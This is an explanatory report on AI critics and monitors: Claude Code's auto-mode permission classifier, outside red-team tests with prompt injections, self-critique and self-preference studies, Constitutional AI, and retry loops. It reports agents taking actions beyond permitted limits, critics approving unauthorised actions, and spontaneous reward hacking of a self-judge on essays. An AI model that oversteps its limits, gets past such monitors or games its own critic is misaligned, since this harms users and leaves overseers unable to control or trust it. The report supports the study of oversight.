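In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added results from tests with outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, which also improved on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

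Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Codex Auto-review on prompt injections. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of which critic is better, because only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without auto mode, which left it almost nothing to catch. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review was 19.03%, so that critic appears to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version before Anthropic published the comparison.

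### Tests by outside researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks with clear goals but deliberately ambiguous limits on what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Of the actions that went beyond the permitted limits, 81.0% got through (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Some of these never reached the classifier, but it also missed 70.3% of the over-limit actions it did judge. Ji and colleagues present this as a stress test that does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different from ordinary use.

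Newer figures come from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November they reported running the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba. They counted only actions that reached a critic. Later they added the missing limits to each request, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the critics judge the same actions again:

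| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, original requests | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| False-rejection rate, original requests | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| One minus both rates | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Miss rate, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False-rejection rate, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

All three critics were close to rubber-stamping on the original requests, by the measure in the third row. The differences between products are less certain, because each critic judged its own agent's actions and the samples were small. Claude Code's figure is based on 24 forbidden actions. Its classifier missed 13 of them at first, but when the researchers repeated the test on the same 24, it missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another. The fall in its miss rate from 70.3% in April to 54% in November could therefore easily be due to chance.

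The critics had little chance of getting most of these cases right. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Once the requests stated the limits, the critics rejected far more of the forbidden actions and fewer of the permitted ones. The agents also improved, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. These results come from complete and correct statements of the limits, which real users may not provide.

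A stronger critic model did not make up for the lack of this information. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's critic with a stronger OpenAI model, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, although OpenAI reported in April that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions. Even with the limits stated, Codex's critic sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

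Seeing tool results helped critics once the limits were clear. In a common test procedure with nine models, critics missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they saw the limits but no tool results, and 4% when they saw both. Claude Code withholds tool results from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions, which makes some ordinary mistakes harder to catch.

### Compared with a person

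Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve" and who may have approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests closely after seeing many of them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most commands are safe.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by planting a dangerous command in a coding study. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.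 The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

Fatigue explains why the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed 83% when fresh. That was possibly because they were working on someone else's code in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. A developer protecting a live database might well do better. The classifier's lead is so large that it would probably still beat typical users in a fairer test, though perhaps not a careful expert.

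Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from who used each mode and for what.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. For the users who ran them, a classifier with a 17% miss rate is a large improvement, but Anthropic acknowledged in March that the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

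The risk depends not only on the miss rate but also on how much agents do, and automatic approval lets them work longer and do more. In the tester study, people missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116. If those rates held in real use, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let through more harm than manual approval. A much smaller increase could be enough if the alternative were a careful person.

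A classifier can therefore be much better than a tired person and still be a single point of failure. Adding the tired person back would not change that, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed in the study. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. A person who saw fewer requests might be more alert, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, but this adds a real second check only if they read the requests more carefully than the testers did.

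## Can a model reliably criticise its own work?

When a model reviews its own work, the same learned weights produce both the error and the verdict on it. A model that is wrong about what a library function does will write code based on that mistake, and will probably approve the code for the same reason. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, identifies this circularity as the main difficulty of self-critique. If an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its own feedback can't fill the gap. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), some critics kept to their own wrong understanding even when researchers gave them the correct answers.

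Self-criticism may work because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it in, however hard it was to find. Models also make careless mistakes that they are able to recognise and may catch on a second reading.

### High catch rate, little gain

Tanveer compared self-review with review by other models, using the 100 olympiad problems described earlier. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Three critics then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers: Gemini itself, OpenAI's mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When a critic rejected a solution, Gemini read the critique and revised the solution once. A program graded the final answers.

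| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| … then corrected | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| … then changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| … then left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct solutions rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| … then changed to a wrong answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| … then left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| **Final accuracy** | **58%** | **64%** | **52%** |

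Self-review had the highest catch rate, 85%, but it also rejected 35% of the correct solutions. Its six-point gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146). The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.0005). Llama-3.1-8B doubled the amount of text the pipeline processed without changing any answers.

Tanveer concludes that it matters more for a critic to be right when it rejects a solution than to catch many errors. That is good advice for a pipeline that revises rejected work, but not for every pipeline. By the rubber-stamping measure introduced earlier, Gemini reviewing its own work scores 0.51 and gpt-oss-20b scores 0.54, so the two were about equally good at telling right from wrong, but Gemini was much stricter. If the critics had only approved or rejected solutions, without prompting revisions, 17% of the solutions Gemini approved would have been wrong,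 compared with 29% for gpt-oss-20b. Strictness hurts when a false rejection leads the generator to change a correct answer.

Self-review looks safer in this experiment than it was, because Gemini ignored 15 of its 18 mistaken critiques. The three it followed each turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In one case, Gemini changed a correct answer of 17 to 7 after its critique used an irrelevant theorem about circles to conclude that the number had to be smaller. If Gemini had followed all 18 critiques and ruined the answer every time, its accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% it achieved with no review. A developer who replaced the generator with one that follows feedback more often could therefore make an apparently harmless critic damaging without changing the critic itself. To anticipate this, the developer would have to count false rejections separately from the damage they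 do.

The experiment can't show why gpt-oss-20b did better. It comes from another company, but it also has a different threshold for rejecting work, and Tanveer tested only one model from another company. The difference in final accuracy between 58% and 64% could also be due to chance (p = 0.238). All the critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so Gemini may have rejected some correct solutions because steps were missing from the excerpt.

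### Revising without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried.

Recent evidence is more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 models with downloadable weights to reconsider their answers without tools, new facts or hints. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It fell in only 10 of 28 tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests reasoning about cause and effect.

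Whether a second attempt helps depends partly on how good the first one was. Let *a* be the initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *h* the share of right answers that it ruins. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*,

which is negative whenever *a* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *h*). Two of Zhang's results show how much this matters. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and ruined 19% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers, on BoolQ, and ruined only 5% of its right ones. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1. The smaller model started at 17%, so it had many errors to correct and few right answers to ruin. The larger one started at 89%, just above its break-even point of about 87%. Part of the smaller model's gain may be a matter of formatting, because Zhang counted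 missing answers as wrong.

The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least. Pressing the models harder to change their answers spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

Training a model to criticise does not necessarily make it a reliable critic of its own work. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a model that became better at programming through such training. However, its results did not improve further when the researchers had it write ten solutions to each problem, criticise each solution 64 times and pick the one with the most favourable verdicts. Repeating the review averages out the critic's random errors, but not the errors it makes every time. The training seems to have helped by improving the model's reasoning before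 it finished an answer.

Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the current frontier, so the rates may not carry over to newer ones. But the same arithmetic applies to newer models, so the more often a model is right the first time, the more selective its self-critic has to be.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a critic's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. It is hard to measure, because a strong model that usually prefers its own answers may be right to do so.

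*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on questions with known answers. The critic chose between a correct answer and a wrong one, one of which it had written itself. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own solution was seldom the wrong one.

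The 86% may not reflect favouritism, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the critic's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the critics chose the replacement nearly as often as their own. Uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

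The control that Roytburg and colleagues added can reverse a conclusion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond the Surface* that self-preference shrinks as models grow. The smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than a panel of three other models did, while the gap for a version 28 times larger was 2.1 points. But the small model's answers were compared with those of a far better model, so guessing alone could have produced a large gap. With the control, the smallest model shows no self-preference on the same benchmark, and the larger version chooses its own inferior answers about 9 points more often than other models' inferior answers.

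The 89.6% is less reassuring than it sounds for a pipeline that relies on self-review, because every wrong answer a self-critic sees is to a question the same model has just got wrong. If the critic approves the answer because the question is too hard, the error gets through just as it would with a biased critic. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Disguising who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a critic that can't tell which answer is right. Fixing that problem requires a more capable critic or one with more information.

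Studies that control for quality in other ways disagree even about the direction of the bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers, and those of related models, slightly higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers that two other AI models had scored as about equally good. Of 20 critics, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers and 3 showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest bias against its own answers. It consistently chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, but chose a given answer in 42% of comparable pairs where it had written neither.

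In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini rejected 35% of its own correct solutions, which also looks like the opposite of self-preference. But Gemini reviewed only its own solutions, so it may be just as strict with other models. A developer therefore can't assume that a self-critic will be lenient or harsh, and has to measure each model on each task.

### Where the work appears in the conversation

A model's judgement of its own work can also depend on how the software presents that work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code and actions either in the conversation where they had produced them or in a new conversation, where the same work appeared in the user's message.

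When the model rated code in a new conversation, it scored code that passed its tests above code that failed them in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the model rated its code in a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The ratings rose mostly for incorrect code, so the model was not just being more generous. In another test, planted instructions led the model to write insecure code. Critics were up to five times as likely to approve this code when they judged it as their own earlier output. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

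Developers can easily overlook this problem because they often test critics on a fixed set of examples. With code that another model had written, the format of the conversation made almost no difference, and the figure stayed at 99%. A simple fix is to move the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Tanveer's critics already worked from separate prompts, so this bias probably doesn't explain his results. A new conversation also doesn't add to the model's knowledge, so it won't help with mistakes that come from not knowing something.

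Simply telling a critic who wrote the work has a smaller effect. Khullar and colleagues found that it usually moved ratings by less than half a point out of ten. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate sets of story ideas. The critics and other models had picked these sets from a common list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The researchers controlled for quality and excluded two critics that barely told the sets apart, giving at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every criterion. After this, they found no overall self-preference when the sets were unlabelled. The label "your own selection" raised ratings and "another language model" lowered them, whether or not the label was true. The difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, similar to the shifts that Khullar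 and colleagues call small, but it could still change the verdict on work close to a threshold.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made self-critique the basis of a training method. They wanted to make a helpful assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, people supplied a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

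The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. It receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and writes a draft. The software then picks one of 16 principles at random and prompts the assistant to identify what is harmful about the draft, then to rewrite it without the harm. This cycle runs four times for each prompt, with a new random principle each time. The same model writes, criticises and revises the draft, so a harm it doesn't detect can survive all four rounds.

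The next step is fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. A pretrained model, which has so far learned only to predict text, learns to imitate the revised answers along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. The training data includes revisions from all four rounds, even those that followed a mistaken critique. Nothing checks the assistant's judgement before this training, so the new model learns to imitate any harmful content the assistant overlooked.

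The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each of a large set of harmful prompts. A feedback model receives both answers with a randomly chosen principle and judges which is less harmful. Its probabilities for the two choices become the label. The feedback model is usually a pretrained model rather than the generator, but in one version of the method it is the helpful assistant that wrote the original drafts. In both cases, no person checks the individual labels, so the feedback model alone determines what counts as less harmful.

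A preference model, a critic that scores each answer, learns from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons. The human comparisons cover only helpfulness, so they provide little protection against a mistake about harm. Finally, the fine-tuned model goes through reinforcement learning with the preference model's score as its reward. The result therefore depends on the preference model, which has learned its standard of harm, including any consistent mistakes, from the feedback model. Bai and colleagues also found that too much of this training made answers preachy and full of stock phrases, an early case of overoptimization.

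Crowdworkers tested the finished models by talking to pairs of them and choosing the less harmful answer, in 8,135 comparisons. Models trained on AI feedback were less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured them, because the crowdworkers had instructions to mark down evasive answers, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. It is still good evidence that the AI's judgement was sound for harms that people recognise and think to look for, but much weaker evidence about its judgement of rare harms or those that the crowdworkers would miss too.

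### What the critiques added

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. They scored both versions with a preference model trained on human judgements of harm. Revisions with a critique scored better for smaller models, but there was little difference for larger ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. The researchers kept the critiques, partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

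The improvement therefore doesn't show that the large models were good at finding faults in their answers. A request to remove harmful content implies that the answer contains some, and the answers to these prompts usually did. In Zhang's terms, the initial accuracy was low, so revision could improve many answers and spoil few. In ordinary use most drafts are acceptable, so a critic that always finds fault would do more damage. Even on these prompts, the answers became less helpful with each round of revision.

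Models may also be better at recognising harmful answers than at finding mistakes in mathematics. When asked, the assistant that helped with the neighbour's wifi could explain that this was an invasion of privacy, so it had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. A model that gets an olympiad problem wrong may not have the knowledge it needs to find the mistake.

### A new principle is not a new critic

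The same model applies every principle, so picking a different principle each time is not the same as consulting several critics. If the feedback model treats a dangerous dose of a medicine as safe, it may well pick the answer recommending that dose whether it is told to choose the wiser, the more ethical or the less harmful answer.

A simple model of the errors shows the limit. Suppose that part of the error in a judgement comes from the wording of the principle, with variance *w*, and an independent part comes from the critic itself, with variance *s*. Averaging the judgements over *k* principles leaves a variance of

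*s* + *w*/*k*.

With 16 principles, the part of the error variance due to wording shrinks to a sixteenth, but the part due to the critic itself does not shrink. The results fit those of Bai and colleagues, who found that labels based on 16 principles produced a more robust preference model than labels based on one. In the revision stage, however, adding principles made the answers more varied but not measurably less harmful.

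The critic may not even apply the principle it receives. *Reflect* (2026) adapted Self-Refine, the repeated self-feedback method described earlier, to judge answers against its own constitution. At first the model seemed to fall back on standards from its earlier training, such as general helpfulness and harmlessness. It performed well only after the prompts were rewritten to keep it to the constitution.

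Developers have continued to use the method. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. The same paper warns that the method can make models less helpful, and that training small models on their own revised answers can cause model collapse, a breakdown in the quality of their output. It cites an experiment with Llama 3-8B in which this happened.

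A principle can still improve a critic's judgement if it supplies information that the critic lacks. *Statutory AI* (2026) tested four rounds of constitutional critique and revision, without further training, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 7B and Qwen 30B. The share of answers that failed the test fell by at least 42 percentage points, and by at least 52 when the critiques were based on legal rules. Coding agents' permission critics improved similarly when users' requests stated what the agent was allowed to do.

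After the constitutional revisions, 14.5% to 42.8% of answers still failed, depending on the model and the judge. The judges were also AI models, and their results sometimes differed. For Mistral 7B, 29.5% of the revised answers were rated as failures with one judge and 42.8% with the other.

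## What happens when work is redone until the critic accepts it?

Some pipelines revise work until the critic approves it, rather than a fixed number of times as Constitutional AI does. For example, one OpenAI team has its agents revise each code change until all the AI reviewers accept it. In such a loop the critic judges several versions of the same work, and one wrong approval lets a bad version through.

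Three kinds of loop are common. In a retry loop, the generator makes a fresh attempt after each rejection, without access to the earlier ones. In best-of-*n* selection, the generator makes *n* attempts, the critic scores them all, and the pipeline delivers the highest-scoring one. In a revision loop, the generator rewrites its work in response to the critic's comments. Unlike training, these loops leave the generator's weights unchanged, but they all favour work that the critic rates highly, whether or not it is good.

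### Retrying a single task

Take one task, and suppose that each attempt is good with probability *g*, independently of the others. As before, *r* is the critic's false-rejection rate, *m* is its miss rate and *A* is its acceptance rate. On each attempt, the critic approves a good answer with probability *g*(1 − *r*), approves a wrong one with probability (1 − *g*)*m*, or rejects the answer. A rejection puts the loop back where it started, with the same odds on the next attempt. If the pipeline allows up to *N* attempts, the probability that it delivers a good answer is

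[*g*(1 − *r*) / *A*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*],

and the probability that it delivers a wrong one is

[(1 − *g*)*m* / *A*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*].

The last bracket in both is the chance that the critic accepts anything within *N* attempts, and it grows with *N*. Because this bracket is the same in both, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − *g*)*m*/*A*, however many attempts the pipeline allows.

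Retrying can still be better than delivering the first answer unchecked. With unlimited attempts, the chance of a good answer rises from *g* by

*g*(1 − *g*)(1 − *r* − *m*) / *A*.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent result and shows that the loop needs 1/*A* attempts on average. The gain depends on 1 − *r* − *m*, the rubber-stamping score. It is zero if the critic is a rubber stamp and negative if the critic approves wrong answers more often than good ones. If *m* is zero, as with a program that checks formal proofs, every accepted answer is good, and false rejections only add attempts.

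### Why a batch of tasks gets worse

Real batches mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that 90% of attempts at the easy tasks are good, compared with 5% at the hard ones. The critic has a miss rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 5%. It approves 87.5% of the attempts at easy tasks, and only 2.3% of those approved attempts are wrong. It approves about 24% of the attempts at hard tasks, and 80% of those are wrong.

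After one pass, most of the hard tasks have dropped out, and they make up about a fifth of the accepted answers. If the pipeline retries every task until the critic accepts something, they make up half:

| Attempts allowed | Good answers per 100 tasks | Wrong answers per 100 tasks | No answer | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 11 | 44 | 19% |
| 2 | 52 | 18 | 30 | 25% |
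| 3 | 54 | 23 | 22 | 30% |
| 5 | 56 | 31 | 13 | 35% |
| 10 | 58 | 38 | 3 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 59 | 41 | 0 | 41% |

Unlimited retries add about 14 good answers and 31 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a good one, even the second attempt is a slight net loss, because it adds 7.2 good answers and 7.4 wrong ones.

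An operator who counts only final results will see an acceptance rate of 100%, which doesn't show how well the generator or the critic performs. The number of attempts is more informative. In this example, 19% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, as are 51% of those accepted on the second and 73% of those accepted on the third. A task the critic has rejected twice is a good one to hand to a person.

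### The resampling ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) identified this limit on what retrying can achieve in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write programs for two sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the exercises' own tests, and used a much larger set of tests to check which ones were correct. The tests are ordinary software rather than a critic model, but the same arithmetic applies. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they used only whole numbers.

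Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. For each model, most exercises were either easy or hard, much as in the example above. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 87% of attempts at the easier 58% of HumanEval exercises and 13% of attempts at the rest, and the tests accepted 25% of its wrong programs. With these values, the formulas give an error rate among accepted programs of 16% after one attempt and 28% with unlimited attempts.

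Stroebl and his co-authors also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. But as the penalty rose, the best limit fell much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

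*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026) bases a planning method called SPLIT on the ceiling. SPLIT uses a small labelled trial to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the critic errs, then divides a computing budget between making attempts and checking them. On published data from mathematics, science and programming, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible plan in every setting. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that plan in at least one setting.

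Fixed rules do badly partly because average success rates don't show how many tasks are very hard. Llama-3-8B solved 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Taking the majority of nine critic verdicts instead of a single verdict raised success by up to 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but made almost no difference on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight critics, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake.

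Extra attempts never lower success in Iyengar's formula, though they can in the analysis by Stroebl and colleagues. The two agree about the ceiling, but Iyengar treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark but not for a pipeline that merges code or sends payments.

Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests missed 1.5% of a weak model's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's, while Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from stronger models were wrong less often. Both can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs to begin with. If 90% of a model's programs are correct, a 31% miss rate leaves about 3% of the accepted ones wrong. If only 10% are correct, a 1.5% miss rate leaves about 12% wrong.

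At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators. When a critic gives scores, an operator can partly correct for this by adjusting the pass mark. After Iyengar reset it so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, 9 of the 19 models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger generator, about as many as chance would produce. A developer who replaces the generator therefore needs to measure the critic again.

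### When the critic rejects good work

False rejections do more damage when few attempts are allowed. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent made one attempt at each of a set of real software problems, and 32.5% of its fixes were correct. When a critic had to approve each fix, the pipeline delivered correct fixes for 25.1% of the problems. The critic also blocked wrong fixes, but this measure doesn't count that benefit. SPLIT used no critic for single attempts, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

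A revision loop can do worse because it can also spoil good answers, as it did in Tanveer's experiment. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, using GPT-4 as both generator and critic. GPT-4 revised its answers for up to 15 rounds, stopping when it approved one. The tasks were making 24 from four numbers, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match, and planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A "mystery" version of the block puzzles disguised the wording. In other runs, a program that makes no mistakes replaced GPT-4 as the critic.

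| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocks | Mystery blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Accuracy with self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Accuracy with perfect checker, up to 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| GPT-4's false-rejection rate | 21% | 96% | 15% | 97% |
| GPT-4's miss rate | 10% | 7% | 19% | 0.5% |
| One minus both rates | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

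In graph colouring and the mystery puzzles, GPT-4 rejected good and bad answers at nearly the same rate, so its verdicts were as uninformative as those of a critic that accepts almost everything. It rejected nearly every correct colouring, and the later attempts were worse. On the ordinary block puzzles it could tell good plans from bad ones, and self-critique helped. The game of 24 fits this pattern less well. The rates in the table suggest that a retry loop would have improved accuracy there, but accuracy fell from 5% to 3%. However, Stechly and colleagues measured those rates on a separate set of answers, and GPT-4's comments were often wrong even when its verdict was right. With only 100 puzzles, the fall could also be due to chance.

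The content of the perfect checker's comments usually mattered little. In graph colouring and the mystery puzzles, 15 fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well as revision. In the game of 24, fresh attempts reached 28%, compared with 36% for revision when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong. Adding what the answer came to raised the revision score by just two percentage points. Comments made a large difference only on the ordinary block puzzles, where accuracy was 60% when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong and 87% when it pointed out the first error. Some of the benefit that developers attribute to self-critique may therefore come from having more attempts.

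Models newer than GPT-4 can show a similar weakness. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When a model rejected its own answer, it looked for the first faulty step and restarted from just before it. Over successive rounds, the models caught a larger share of the wrong answers but recognised a smaller share of the correct ones.

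This decline could occur even if the model does not become harsher from round to round. Correct answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop at the first check. The remaining correct answers include those the model has already misjudged, and it may well misjudge them again. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the model the same set of answers at every round.

The loops still did more good than harm. They corrected 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. By the break-even formula given earlier, a loop with these rates would lower the accuracy of any model that was initially right more than about 73% of the time. Better feedback could raise that threshold. A restart was 2.7 times as likely to succeed if the model had gone back far enough to remove the first real error.

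### Picking the best of several attempts

Best-of-*n* selection always delivers an answer, however strict the critic is. Its weakness is that it searches for whatever the critic scores highest. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong in a way that earns the top score. A single attempt delivers such an answer 1% of the time, the best of 8 about 8%, and the best of 100 about 63%.

Iyengar proves that, as *n* grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. That share can be better or worse than the critic's average performance. With a score that combined several critics, picking the top answer was right for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for picking at random among the answers a critic accepted. On GPQA, picking by the same score was right only about 43% of the time, while using a single accept-or-reject verdict per answer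 was right 46% to 49% of the time.

With a good critic, choosing among several attempts can be well worth the extra computation. OpenHands, which develops open-source coding agents, trained a small critic to score a whole attempt, including the agent's messages and actions. Its *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that choosing the critic's highest-scoring attempt out of eight solved 73.8% of the software problems in the test, compared with 57.9% for choosing at random. A perfect critic would have reached 100%, so this one closed a little over a third of the gap. Accepting the first attempt above a set score did at least as well, gaining 17.7 points over random choice with an average of only 1.35 attempts per problem.

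These figures cover only problems that the agent solved in some attempts and failed in others. That is a sensible way to measure how well a critic chooses, but it excludes problems that the agent never solves, where a retry loop can deliver only wrong answers. The gain across all problems would be smaller, and the figures don't measure how often the critic would accept a wrong fix when no right one was available.

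OpenHands also tested critics on real use, measuring the probability that a critic rates a successful piece of work higher than an unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark data scored 0.45 to 0.48, and training on whether the agent's code survived in users' projects raised this to 0.69. Such a critic would still rank nearly a third of the pairs wrongly, so a loop that relies on it needs another check.

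### Scores that rise when the work doesn't improve

Repeated feedback can cause critic capture without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 college application essays for five rounds. After each round, the same model commented on the essay and scored it out of ten. Human readers, mostly with humanities degrees or teaching experience, scored the essays by the same criteria. Three people read each version, and nobody read more than one version from the same run.

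With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Only for grammar and punctuation did both sets of scores keep rising. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds, so the extra revisions improved the essays somewhat.

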